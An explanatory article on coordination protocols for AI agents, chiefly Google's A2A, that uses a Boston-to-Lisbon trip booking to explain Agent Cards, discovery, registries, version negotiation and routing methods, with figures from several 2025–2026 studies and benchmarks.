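# Coordination protocols for AI agents: routing messages between users and agents and tracking the state of the dialogue

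## What coordination protocols for AI agents do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and can act through software tools or other agents. A coordination protocol is a published set of rules by which such programs, often built by different companies, pass jobs to one another and track each job's progress. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol as rules that fix the format, sequence and meaning of the messages that programs exchange. Agent protocols are older than language models. In the early 1990s, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) defined message types for software agents, such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language, structured each message into fields for sender, receiver and content. Current protocols do a similar job for agents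 that can read and write ordinary language. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025.

### One request from start to finish

Planning a trip is the stock example in this field, and A2A Protocol's *What is A2A?*, an early page of the project's documentation, uses it. In a small version, a user writes to an AI assistant: "Book me a flight from Boston to Lisbon on May 14, back on the 18th, and a hotel near the center." The assistant can't book flights or hotels itself, but a second company runs a flight agent and a third runs a hotel agent. In this exchange, the assistant is the client agent, which sends requests on the user's behalf, and the other two are remote agents, which run elsewhere. The assistant is also an orchestrator because it chooses among agents and assembles their answers.

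The assistant first has to find out that the flight agent exists and what it can do, which is called discovery. In A2A, it does this by reading an Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's skills, addresses and login requirements. The next step is routing, or deciding which agent, if any, receives a given message. The assistant's model compares the request with the skills on the cards, then sends the flight part to one agent and the hotel part to the other. It would answer a question about the time in Lisbon itself.

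Information is most easily lost when the assistant forwards a request. The flight agent sees only the message the assistant writes, not the user's conversation. If the user mentioned a bad knee last week and the assistant leaves that out, the flight agent will search for seats without considering legroom. The flight agent replies by opening a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a recorded status. It also returns a context identifier, which groups all the tasks and messages in this conversation between the two agents.

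The flight agent then queries fares through its own tools, while the assistant sees only that the task is in progress. Suppose the cheapest fare excludes a checked bag. The flight agent pauses the task and asks the assistant how many bags the user will check. The assistant may already have the answer from earlier in the chat. If it doesn't, it asks the user, who types "just one". That reply has to reach the flight agent attached to the right task, because the hotel agent may be waiting at the same moment to hear how many guests to expect, and "just one" would answer that question too.

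Finally, the flight agent marks its task as completed and attaches the itinerary as an artifact, an output that A2A keeps separate from messages. The flight leaves Boston in the evening and lands on May 15, so the hotel stay should start a night later than the user's message suggests. The hotel agent has no access to the itinerary, which was exchanged between two other companies. The assistant has to send the hotel agent the new date, ideally before it confirms a room, and then give the user a single answer.

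A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a 2025 documentation page, describes a similar chain in which an agent books a flight to Helsinki, then a hotel "based on" that flight, with a snowmobile trip booked in parallel. One remote agent handles all three bookings under one context identifier and can look up the flight itself. If the flight and hotel were handled by two companies, the hotel company's agent could not do this.

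### Why a model needs machinery around it

A language model doesn't retain text from one call to the next. When a chatbot appears to remember what somebody typed ten minutes ago, the program around the model has included the earlier conversation in the new call, up to the limit of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. So when the message "just one" reaches the flight company, ordinary software has to find the right conversation and include it in the call before the model can interpret the message.

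The context identifier is the key for that lookup. MuleSoft, an integration software company, makes a broker that passes work among agents. According to its documentation, when a caller reuses a context identifier, the broker adds the earlier conversation to each new task. A caller who sends a new identifier by mistake therefore gets an agent that appears to have no record of that conversation.

The other difficulty is that the assistant cannot look inside the flight agent. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains much of A2A's design by the assumption that the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but never the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies have reasons to want this, including intellectual property and security, both of which the protocol's documentation mentions. If one company ran both agents, the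 assistant could query a shared database to see whether a seat was on hold. When different companies run them, the assistant has only the flight agent's reports, so the form of those reports matters a great deal.

### Three kinds of connection

The trip involves three kinds of connection, and people often confuse the protocols for them.

The user's app has to connect to the agent. The main protocol for linking code editors to coding agents is the Agent Client Protocol. Web and phone apps can use AG-UI (the Agent–User Interaction Protocol), which sends the agent's output to the screen piece by piece and the user's input back to the agent.

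Agents also have to connect to tools, which they can do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), originally developed by Anthropic. Each MCP tool has a description of its input and output. The assistant might use one to read the user's calendar, and the flight agent might use one to query its fare database.

A2A is the main protocol for connecting the assistant to the flight agent. A2A Protocol's own post, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), describes MCP as a vertical layer between an agent and its tools, and A2A as a horizontal layer between peers. This distinction is useful but a little too simple. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, point out that the boundary depends on the interaction, not on the code behind the address, and that one system may well offer both interfaces.

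A protocol is also different from a software framework. Frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit are toolkits for building agents. The flight company and the assistant's maker can use different frameworks, and neither needs to know which one the other uses, as long as their agents communicate through the same protocol. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026), for instance, announces an update to Microsoft's Agent Framework that lets agents built with it call A2A agents elsewhere or be reachable as A2A agents themselves. Frameworks and protocols can also change independently. IBM's BeeAI platform, for example, switched from another protocol to A2A.

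Three other protocols share the initials of that earlier one, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). They are the Agent Client Protocol for code editors, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe (Branscombe, 2026, *The protocol proliferation problem*), and the Agent Connect Protocol of the agntcy project. "ACP" usually means IBM's protocol in texts about agents delegating work to one another, and almost certainly means the Agent Client Protocol in texts about programming tools.

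There are many of these protocols, and Branscombe quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who calls the situation a "land grab". The most systematic attempt to sort them is by Sander and colleagues, who compared nine open-source protocols on five dimensions. All nine had working code and some sign of adoption. One dimension is the counterparty, meaning whether the protocol connects an agent to another agent, to "context" (tools and data), or to both. Another is interaction state, meaning whether the protocol has a unit of work that persists across several messages. The others are how a client discovers the other side, what kind of payload the messages carry, and whether the two sides must use one fixed message format, can choose from several, or can negotiate a new one as they go.

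| Protocol | Connects an agent to | Session state | Discovery | Message formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | tools and data | no | static | several |
| agents.json | tools and data | no | static | one |
| A2A | agents | yes | centralized | several |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | agents | yes | centralized | several |
| agntcy | agents | yes | centralized | several |
| LangChain Agent Protocol | agents | yes | static | one |
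| Agora | agents | yes | static | negotiable |
| Agent Network Protocol | agents | yes | centralized | negotiable |
| LMOS | both | yes | hybrid | several |

"Static" means the client must already know the address, and "centralized" means a registry can supply it. A2A counts as centralized because it allows a registry, although a client can also fetch a card directly from an agent's site. MCP and agents.json payloads contain only structured data, while the other seven protocols also carry conversational text.

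The most important pattern here is in the session column, where every protocol that connects agents to agents keeps state and neither of the two that serve only tools and data does. The classification covers nine protocols that Sander and colleagues chose in July 2025. It lists IBM's protocol separately, although its makers have since merged it into A2A. It also leaves out protocols that connect user interfaces to agents, such as AG-UI and the Agent Client Protocol.

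### How A2A got here

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and transferred it on June 23 to the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM had launched its own Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) a month before A2A. On August 29, 2025, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that IBM would wind down development of ACP and move its team's work into A2A, and that Blair would join A2A's steering committee alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on March 12, 2026. According to Ghumare, nearly all the guides from 2025, including Ghumare's own, are now wrong about the individual fields. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026; Agentic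 AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The Linux Foundation hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, so A2A's ownership changed little. More than 150 organizations now back the protocol.

### Do agents need a protocol of their own?

Sceptics doubt that these protocols are necessary. Companies have sold airline seats to one another's software through ordinary web interfaces for decades, and a language model can read an interface's documentation and fill in the fields. If that is too difficult, the flight company can wrap its agent as an MCP tool, which the assistant can call like any other.

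Supporters reply that agents are different. Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, published on A2A's first anniversary, says that "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous." This slogan is a weak answer to the sceptic's first suggestion, because A2A is itself a web interface. Version 1.0 defines three equivalent ways to carry its messages, one of which is plain HTTP with JSON, the technique most web services use. The LangChain Agent Protocol is also an ordinary web interface, and it keeps multi-turn conversations without difficulty. The web can clearly carry this kind of exchange. The disagreement is over whether the companies involved should all arrange it in the same way, and the flight agent is a good test case.

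A tool works well for a fare search, in which the assistant sends an origin, a destination and a date and gets back a list of prices. Jones and Blount concede that a skill with a simple pattern of use could be an MCP tool. This concession carries some weight because Jones is a vice president of the foundation that hosts A2A. A2A also lets an agent answer a simple request with a single message and no task.

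A booking is harder, because the flight agent may need to ask something. *Agents are not tools*, an essay on Google's developer forum, explains that a tool has finished its action when it returns, whereas an agent may return with the action half done and never complete it. In the essay's example, a change of address never goes through because the user never verifies the new one. If the flight agent is a simple tool that returns text, and it returns "What name is on the passport?", the assistant's model has to infer from the wording that nothing has been booked. In A2A, the task has a status that marks it as paused for input, and ordinary code can check that without interpreting any prose.

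The sceptic can reasonably reply that the tool could return a status field along with a booking reference, and a second tool could accept the missing name. MCP has also added related features. Its June 2025 revision lets a server ask the user for missing details, a feature known as elicitation, and its November 2025 revision added experimental support for long-running tasks. A commenter in *How do A2A and MCP relate?*, a discussion among A2A's followers, also accepts that an agent wrapped as an MCP server can do agent-to-agent work, but holds that MCP's designers had other uses in mind. The ability to ask for missing information therefore separates the two protocols less clearly than it did when A2A appeared.

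Much the same goes for work that takes hours. The user might say, "Book it if the price drops below $600 this week," but no web request stays open that long. Ghumare warns that A2A's default, in which the client waits for the task to finish or pause, is likely to cause time-outs even on a twenty-minute job. A2A also lets the client check on the task at intervals, receive a stream of updates, or register an address where the flight agent can send them. All three are familiar techniques, and a private interface could offer any of them.

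Supporters' remaining claim is that a remote agent is responsible for the meaning of its answer. An assistant that uses a tool must turn "a reasonable flight" into a maximum price and a maximum number of stops, and if the result is silly, the assistant's translation is at fault. It could instead pass the phrase to an agent that knows about flights and leave the judgment to it. Google gives a more demanding example, an agent called FoldRun that predicts the shapes of proteins. FoldRun chooses among three prediction models according to the molecule and adjusts its settings according to the confidence of the predictions. A biologist's assistant could hardly specify all that in advance.

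This seems to me-free ground for the supporters, but it comes at a price.

Correction: the line above should read, "The supporters are on their firmest ground here, but it comes at a price."

The drawback is that the assistant cannot easily check the result. If the flight agent earns a commission from one airline, it may favor that airline's flights, and the assistant sees neither its search nor its reasons. *Agents are not tools* acknowledges that a tool's results are easy to interpret because its inputs and outputs are tightly constrained. A2A's supporters want similar constraints when money changes hands. In Jones and Blount's restaurant example, a manager's agent discusses an ingredient order with suppliers over A2A, but the checkout and the proof of payment authorization travel as structured data under two other protocols, UCP and AP2.

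The best argument for a shared protocol is that it reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. If 20 assistants each need to work with 50 travel agents through private interfaces, developers may have to write up to 1,000 integrations. The Agentic AI Foundation says engineers in supply chain and financial services kept running into this problem. With one protocol, each of the 70 parties implements it once. The saving is smaller than these numbers suggest, because A2A does not settle what counts as a "refundable" fare, and travel companies would still have to agree on that among themselves. An assistant with only two partners would also save very little.

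Language models may also make private integrations cheaper. Agents using Agora, one of the nine protocols in the table, begin in plain language and then negotiate a more efficient format. Sander and colleagues note that this negotiation takes extra text and time. They expect no single protocol to win and predict a stack of layers, with simple fixed formats for tools and richer, stateful protocols for long exchanges between agents. They present this layering as a proposal and ran no experiment to test it. Under the proposal, the flight company would offer the fare search as an MCP tool and the booking as an A2A task, with the payment in a fixed format that both sides can check.

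## Agent discovery: how a client learns which agents exist

In the Lisbon trip, discovery ends when the assistant has a list of flight agents and hotel agents, with enough detail about each to send it a request. Choosing among them is routing, which comes afterwards, and finding out which company runs an agent is a question of identity. Any of the three can fail while the others succeed. The assistant might discover a working flight agent run by a swindler, or it might have fifty genuine cards and still send the hotel request to an airline.

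Discovery and routing sometimes overlap. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft from the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, defines discovery as the ability to find "the right tool or another agent" and to learn enough to interact with it. Finding the "right" agent involves a choice, so a directory that returns five flight agents in ranked order has already done part of the routing. According to the draft, discovery can happen before or during a task. The assistant could load its flight and hotel partners when it starts up, and look for a snowmobile agent only when a user wants a snowmobile.

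### What an Agent Card contains

The Agent Card is a file in JSON, a text format that arranges data in labeled fields. Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields, and eight of them are mandatory. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, describes each one. The flight agent's card might contain the following:

| Field | Mandatory | The flight agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | Flight Booking Agent |
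| `description` | yes | Finds, books and changes flights |
| `version` | yes | 2.3.0 |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | three addresses, in order of preference |
| `capabilities` | yes | streaming and a fuller card after login, but no push notifications |
| `defaultInputModes` | yes | plain text, JSON |
| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | plain text, JSON, PDF |
| `skills` | yes | fare search, flight booking |
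| `provider` | no | the company's name and website |
| `securitySchemes` | no | OAuth 2.0 |
| `securityRequirements` | no | OAuth 2.0, with permission to make bookings |
| `documentationUrl` | no | a link to a developers' guide |
| `iconUrl` | no | a link to a logo |
| `signatures` | no | none |

The `version` field is the release number of the flight agent, not the version of A2A. The input and output modes are standard names for file formats. A client that can't display a PDF can list the formats it accepts in its request.

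The `provider` field is optional, so the flight company can leave its name out. Anyone who writes a card can also put another company's name in the field. A2A addresses this with an optional signature, but the signature only helps a client that has reason to trust the signer's key.

Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and tags. The booking skill's description might be "Books one-way and return flights for up to nine passengers", with "flights" and "travel" as tags. The company can add example requests, such as "Book a return flight from Boston to Lisbon in May". It can also set login rules for individual skills, such as stricter rules for booking flights than for viewing fares.

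A skill looks like an MCP tool, but a client cannot call it. An A2A message has no field for naming a skill, so the assistant writes to the agent as a whole and the agent works out what to do. A skill also has no list of parameters. The flight company can say in the description that it needs the name on the passport, but ordinary code cannot check a request against that sentence. Google Cloud's reference describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept". Orchestrators read skills when deciding where to send work, so Ghumare regards the example requests in them as closer to product copy than to documentation.

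Capabilities are stricter. If the flight card does not declare push notifications, the agent must return a specific error to any client that tries to set them up. If the user is waiting for a fare below $600, the assistant can see from the card that it has to keep checking or hold a stream open. Corti, which sells AI for health care, tells developers in its *Agent cards* documentation to expect `pushNotifications` to be false until it has built the feature. The capabilities field can also list extensions, which are additions to the protocol with their own identifiers. If the flight company marks an extension as required, a client that doesn't declare support for it gets an error.

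The login fields cover five schemes: a simple key, standard HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The card describes how to log in but should not contain passwords or keys. The assistant's maker has to obtain those separately, perhaps by signing a contract with the flight company, so a client can discover an agent but lack the credentials to use it.

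### Picking an address and a version

Each entry in `supportedInterfaces` has a web address, a version of A2A and a binding, the protocol's term for a way to carry messages. The three official bindings are JSON-RPC, gRPC, and plain HTTP with JSON. Suppose the flight company lists these:

1. gRPC, version 1.0
2. JSON-RPC, version 1.0
3. JSON-RPC, version 0.3

The assistant supports version 1.0 over JSON-RPC or plain HTTP. Following the rules in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it goes down the list, skips the gRPC entry and uses the second. The company's order of preference determines the choice, and the client's preferences matter only by limiting what it supports. The assistant loses nothing by skipping gRPC, because the bindings are equivalent. If the entry includes a `tenant` value, the assistant copies it into every request, which lets a company run several agents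 behind one address.

Every request must also include the header `A2A-Version: 1.0`. If the header is missing, the agent must assume version 0.3. A client that omits it can therefore get a version error even from an agent that supports the client's version.

When no entry matches, the client and agent can't negotiate an alternative. The client either gives up after reading the card or sends a request anyway and receives a `VersionNotSupportedError`. The assistant would then have to find another flight agent or tell the user that it can't book. The specification's example of this error lists the versions the agent supports, which at least helps a developer fix the problem.

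The mismatch can appear earlier than that. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, tested both versions of the client against three servers: one on version 0.3, one on 1.0, and one on 1.0 with support for 0.3 switched on. Five of the six pairings worked, but the old client failed with the plain 1.0 server before sending any message. It expected the single `url` field of a 0.3 card, which version 1.0 replaced with the list of interfaces, so it rejected the 1.0 card as invalid. Ghumare says the same mismatch ends in a version error from the server. Both accounts can be right, since an old client that already has the address from somewhere else would get as far as sending a request.

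To fix this, the company running the server has to list a 0.3 entry in the card and turn on a compatibility setting, which is off by default. The test used only the Python version of A2A's software kit and a toy agent that returns one greeting, so it is good evidence about reading cards but weak evidence about long bookings with several questions. The specification also warns that a client that automatically falls back to an older version can lose features unnoticed. A client that depends on something new in 1.0 should request 1.0 and accept an error if the server doesn't support it.

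### The fixed web path and the fuller card

The standard place for a card is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's own domain. Software already uses the "well-known" prefix to find other files at predictable paths. The assistant adds the card's path to the flight company's domain and makes an ordinary web request. The file was named `agent.json` until July 30, 2025, so a client built from an early guide may request the old path.

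The A2A project's guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, explains that because the path is fixed, a client only has to find the agent's domain. This helps when the user asks to book with a particular company, but not when the user just asks for a flight, because A2A has no list of the domains that publish cards.

Ghumare advises companies to keep the card public, since new clients can't discover an agent whose card requires a login. But Corti requires a login for its card. The project's guide allows this when a card contains something sensitive, such as the address of an internal system.

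As a compromise, A2A also lets an agent publish a short card openly and give a fuller one to clients that log in. The public card has to declare this under its capabilities. The flight company could show fare search to everyone but show booking at negotiated corporate fares only to customers with a contract. A client that retrieves the fuller card should use it instead of the public one for the rest of the session, or until the card's version changes. Because the agent can return different details to different clients, two assistants may correctly report different skills for the same agent.

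### Registries and manual configuration

If the user wants a flight but hasn't named an agent, the assistant needs something like a directory. A registry is a service that collects Agent Cards and answers queries about them, for example "agents with a flight-booking skill that support streaming". Its operator can vet the agents, remove bad ones and show some cards only to certain clients. This is very useful in a large company, where somebody has to decide which agents employees may use. However, somebody must run the service, and everybody else must trust the operator's selection.

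Stored copies of a card can also become outdated. Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for workplace agents, stores its own copy of a card when a customer registers an agent. According to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, the customer has to update that copy after an upgrade changes the card. When clients fetch the card from the fixed path, ordinary web caching mostly solves this problem, because the server can state how long a copy remains valid and the client can then check for a newer one.

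A2A standardizes the card, but its specification still defines no standard registry interface, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a November explainer by Rijo (2026). An assistant that searches three registries may therefore need separate code for each, and the flight company may have to register in three different ways. This is a smaller version of the integration problem that a shared protocol is supposed to remove. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists consolidating registry work among the project's plans.

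The remaining option is manual configuration, in which a developer lists the cards, or their addresses, in the assistant's settings file. This is probably the sensible choice for an assistant with one flight partner and one hotel partner. The developer has already established each company's identity by signing a contract with it, and strangers can't add themselves to the list. Manual configuration becomes a burden when there are many partners or they change their cards often, and it can't find agents the developer doesn't already know about.

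### Naming services and the missing vocabulary

The Domain Name System (DNS) lets a person type a name without knowing the numerical address behind it, and several projects aim to do something similar for agents. The simplest puts a small record in DNS itself. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack*, by Agent Community, the group behind one such design, gives the example of a client that needs the support agent for a company called Acme. A record under Acme's domain supplies the agent's address and protocol, while its skills and login rules stay in a card or a registry. The gain over A2A's fixed path is modest, since the client must know the domain in both cases. However, the record also works for agents that use other protocols, and the client doesn't have to try one path after another to find out which protocol an agent uses.

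Two designs from 2025 are more ambitious. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a registry that ties each agent's name to a digital certificate, so a client that looks up a name can also check who holds it. It is meant to work with A2A, MCP and other protocols. AgentDNS gives agents and tools structured names and adds plain-language search and shared arrangements for login and payment. Combining discovery with identity and, in AgentDNS, billing would spare the assistant a separate account with every travel company, but it would also give a good deal of power to whoever runs the service. A certificate can show that a certain company holds a name, but not that the company's agent books flights competently.

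A2A requires every skill on an agent's card to have tags, but it has no list of approved tags and doesn't define what they mean. One company may use "flights", another "air-travel" and a third "aviation", and a registry that matches exact keywords will find only one of them. A language model can recognize that the three are related, which is a large part of why free-form tags work at all. But it can't tell from the tags whether "booking" includes taking payment or only holding a seat for 24 hours. The file formats and login schemes on the same card come from published standards, so ordinary code can compare them exactly.

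### How many agents a client can find

The most direct evidence on deployment comes from *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), which probed 36.1 million registered domains over HTTPS for an Agent Card. The domains came from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. After discarding error pages, unrelated files and anything that lacked one of the eight mandatory fields, the study found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

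In more than 95% of the cards, the name, description, provider, skills and a few links together fit into six kilobytes, roughly two pages of text. Two annotators read all 310 cards and labeled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They judged only the text, so the scan counts published cards, some of which may describe agents that don't work.

The true number of A2A agents is probably much higher. The scan could not find agents on private networks or cards that exist only in a registry or settings file. It would also have missed cards behind a login, such as Corti's. Vectara, which sells AI search, lists a nonstandard path for its version 1.0 cards in its documentation, *A2A Protocol*, so a scan that checked only the standard path would not find them. If the researchers requested cards only from registered domains, they also missed agents hosted on subdomains.

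The validity check may have removed others. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues required every field that is mandatory in version 1.0, including the list of interfaces. A card in the plain 0.3 format has no such list and would have failed. Version 1.0 came out only in March 2026, so many cards could have failed for this reason. The figure of 310 is best read as a minimum for agents that a stranger could find with the current rules, and it is weak evidence of use between partners.

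The Linux Foundation counts more than 150 organizations that support A2A. Google announced the protocol with "more than 50 technology partners" in April 2025, according to Rijo, so the list roughly tripled in a year. It includes the three largest cloud companies, whose platforms can all host A2A agents. But an organization can support A2A by adding it to a product without running any agents itself, and one customer of that product may run hundreds. The count shows that large companies expect the protocol to matter, though it doesn't measure how often one company's agent gives work to another's.

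The caption to the image at the top of Rijo's explainer gives a less flattering figure of 5 out of 22 AI firms using A2A, but it doesn't list the firms or define "use". Adoption would differ greatly among makers of language models, advertising companies and sellers of office software, so the figure deserves little weight without the list.

A2A also trails MCP in downloads. The personal website veda.ng reports 14 million downloads of A2A's software from PyPI, the main library of Python packages, and 328 million of MCP's. Automated builds inflate both numbers, and the big AI companies include MCP's package in their own kits, so many developers download it without choosing it. But packaging alone probably doesn't explain a ratio of 23 to 1. Another reason may be that nearly every agent needs tools, while only some need an agent that another company runs.

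## Routing: choosing the agent that gets a request

Once the assistant has found some agents, it must decide which of them, if any, should receive each message. The part of the program that makes this decision is the router. It takes a message *m*, a set of candidate agents *C* and the dialogue state *s*, which is whatever a program must have at that moment to interpret the message and act on it correctly. It returns a list of agents from *C*, each with an instruction:

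route(*m*, *C*, *s*) → [(agent₁, instruction₁), …, (agentₙ, instructionₙ)]

The list has two entries for the Lisbon request and none for "What time is it in Lisbon?", which the assistant answers by itself. The list should also be empty when the user asks for something the assistant is not allowed to do, such as charging a stranger's credit card.

A router can need the state of the dialogue to choose an agent. For example, "Make it the 19th" could refer to the return flight or the hotel, and the agents' descriptions don't show which. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) includes the state in its definition of routing. Its system helps engineers machine titanium rotor blades. At each turn, a central agent uses the query and the current state to choose an agent, write an instruction for it and update the state. The state covers loaded files, earlier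 results and the agents called so far. The router in *ACE-Router* (2026) similarly receives examples of the user's past interactions along with the agents' descriptions.

Researchers also use "routing" for the choice between a cheaper and a stronger language model for the same job. The benchmark in *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) has 87 questions, and a router must send each one to either a lightweight model or a full agent with tools. Both can attempt any of the questions, so the router trades accuracy against time and money. The flight and hotel agents are not interchangeable in this way, because even a capable hotel agent cannot issue a plane ticket. A router faces both problems when several agents offer the same service, and *Towards Generalized Routing* (2025) covers both.

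### Methods and their typical errors

With fixed rules, a developer writes conditions such as "if the message contains 'flight' or 'fly', send it to the flight agent." Rules run instantly, cost almost nothing, and make it clear why a message went where it did. They fail on wording the developer didn't foresee. "Get me to Lisbon by the 15th" contains neither word, and "Is there a hotel near my flight's terminal?" contains one of them but belongs to the hotel agent.

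Similarity matching handles unexpected wording better. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The developer computes a vector for each skill description in advance. When a message arrives, the router computes its vector and picks the skill whose vector is at the smallest angle to it. This takes one call to a small model. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), the closest of 121 tools was the right one 92.1% of the time, and the search took less than 91 milliseconds. Errors typically come from texts that are close in meaning but differ in function, such as "cancel my flight" and "books flights". *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) explains that this gets worse as a library grows, because the vectors of its descriptions get closer together and near-duplicates push the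 right one out of the top results.

An older form of matching compares words. *SSR* (Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca, 2026) extracts words and word pairs from each Agent Card and scores the card by adding up the weights of those it shares with the request. A word that appears in *n* of *N* cards has a weight of ln((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)) + 1, so rarer words count for more. Among 1,000 cards, a word on 400 weighs 1.9 and a word on three weighs 6.5. Anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it, but the method misses synonyms, as does a registry that matches exact keywords.

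The third approach presents the agents to a language model as tools. The prompt lists each agent's name and description as a function, and the model replies with a call to one or more of them. The model can use the earlier conversation, split a request into parts and write its own instructions for the agents. *Towards Generalized Routing* describes this approach as the cornerstone of current multi-agent frameworks. The drawback is that every description takes up space in every call. With 1,000 agents, Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues measured prompts of 63,645 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a delay of 2.6 seconds, compared with 767 tokens and 0.8 seconds when the prompt listed only ten. Models also tend to favor agents near the top of the list. The client puts the card's free text in its model's prompt, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe, so a company can write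 that text to get its agent chosen.

A developer can also train a small model on requests labeled with the right agents. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (Bala, 2026) did this with 3,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and a catalog of 12 data-analysis agents. Four in ten prompts needed two or three agents. The trained model scores each agent from 0 to 1, and the router selects every agent that scores at least 0.6. The paper's main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a router omits a right agent or adds a wrong one. The small model scored 89.6 and took 50 milliseconds per request. GPT-4o, given the full catalog but no examples, scored 41.5 and took about two seconds. Similarity matching scored 42.6, but a simple classifier trained on the same kind of vectors reached 71.8, so most of the gain came from the labeled examples.

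That comparison favors the trained model. Automatic rules produced the labels, and the small model was trained on 2,400 labeled examples, while GPT-4o, now an old model, had no such training. The result shows that a router can be trained on one company's way of dividing up work, which is useful inside that company. The trained router's main weakness is that it covers only the agents in its training data. Adding a second hotel company to the assistant requires collecting new examples and training the router again. The cutoff also has to be chosen carefully, because F1 on Bala's tuning data was 73 with a cutoff of 0.5, 90 with 0.6 and 84 with 0.7.

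Whichever method a developer chooses, ordinary code should check the output before acting on it. The usual check uses a schema, a machine-readable description of the data's required form. In the machining system, the model must return a JSON object that names the agent, the instruction, and the files and types of tool needed. If the object doesn't fit the schema, the program discards it and chooses an agent based on keywords in the request and the available files. An assistant could instead ask the user.

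A schema check catches an agent name that the model invented, but not a hotel request sent to the flight agent, because the flight agent's name is valid. It catches even less with A2A agents, because their skills have no list of parameters against which code could check the instruction.

### AgentGate

In *AgentGate* (2026), Cheng, Cui and colleagues combine several of these methods in one router. It runs on a small open-weight model, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on or near the user's device, so that most requests never have to reach a cloud model. A retrieval step first narrows the registry to a few candidates, each with a name, a description and a list of the arguments it requires. The model then chooses one of four actions:

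- call one agent
- plan a sequence of several agents
- answer directly
- escalate, which means rejecting or deferring the request for reasons of safety, privacy or authorization

If the action is to answer or escalate, the router stops. Otherwise it calls the model again to name the agent and fill in its arguments, or to write an ordered plan with arguments for every step. Each call also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the lower of the two scores falls below a threshold, a stronger cloud model repeats the process.

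Ordinary code backs up the model throughout. It escalates requests that contain sensitive wording and uses simple patterns to fill in missing times and places. If the model names no valid agent, the code picks the candidate whose description shares the most words with the request.

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,200 requests for services such as flight booking, lodging and food delivery, and reserved 400 for the final test. It includes agents with overlapping descriptions and requests with misleading "first … then" wording. The table compares AgentGate, running on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, with three alternatives. One, "retrieve and rank", classifies the action and then picks the best-matching agent. Another, "tool calling", gives the same Qwen model the candidates as ordinary tools.

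| Method | Right action | Right agent | Exact arguments | Exact plan | Escalations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 74% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 78% | 0% |
| Retrieve and rank | 92.5% | 92.25% | 86% | 80.25% | 80% |
| Tool calling | 24% | 46% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| AgentGate | 94.25% | 88% | 93.25% | 80.75% | 100% |

AgentGate was better than retrieve and rank at filling in arguments and identifying requests that should go no further. Retrieve and rank, the simpler method, scored about four points higher at picking the agent.

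The tool-calling row looks odd because its scores match those of a router that escalates every request. The tool-calling router caught every request that needed escalation, but only 24% of its escalations were correct, and it also chose the right action 24% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a properly configured model can route with tools.

This row also has the highest plan score, 86%, which makes the plan column doubtful. The score is probably this high because an empty plan counts as exact whenever a request needs no plan. In a separate test on 50 requests, all five configurations scored 86% on plans, even though they differed on other measures. AgentGate's 80.75% is therefore weak evidence that it can plan a trip like the one to Lisbon.

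AgentGate picked the right agent 93% of the time with Phi-3.5-mini but only 24% with Mistral-7B. In a small test of four models, training on routing examples made three better at producing exact arguments. But three also got worse at picking the agent, including Qwen2.5-7B, which got worse at both. AgentGate was also slow, taking about 3.2 seconds per request on one graphics processor, and sending uncertain requests to the cloud model didn't improve results. Cheng and colleagues present the cloud test as a feasibility check and say the router still needs a better way to decide when to use the cloud model.

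### More agents and similar descriptions

AgentGate chose from a short list of candidates. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) measured how routing changes as the list grows. Gillespie and Perry used the catalog of a workplace assistant in commercial use, which has 110 agents with 584 tools between them, and asked three language models to route requests with 10 to 110 agents available. GPT-4o wrote 4,105 test requests. Another 1,435 were sampled from real users, and three linguists labeled the suitable tools for each of these.

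When a request named its tool, as in "send a Gmail", F1 stayed above 90 at every size. The table shows F1 for requests that only described a need, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". For the "shortlist" columns, an embedding model first cut the 584 tools to the 20 closest matches.

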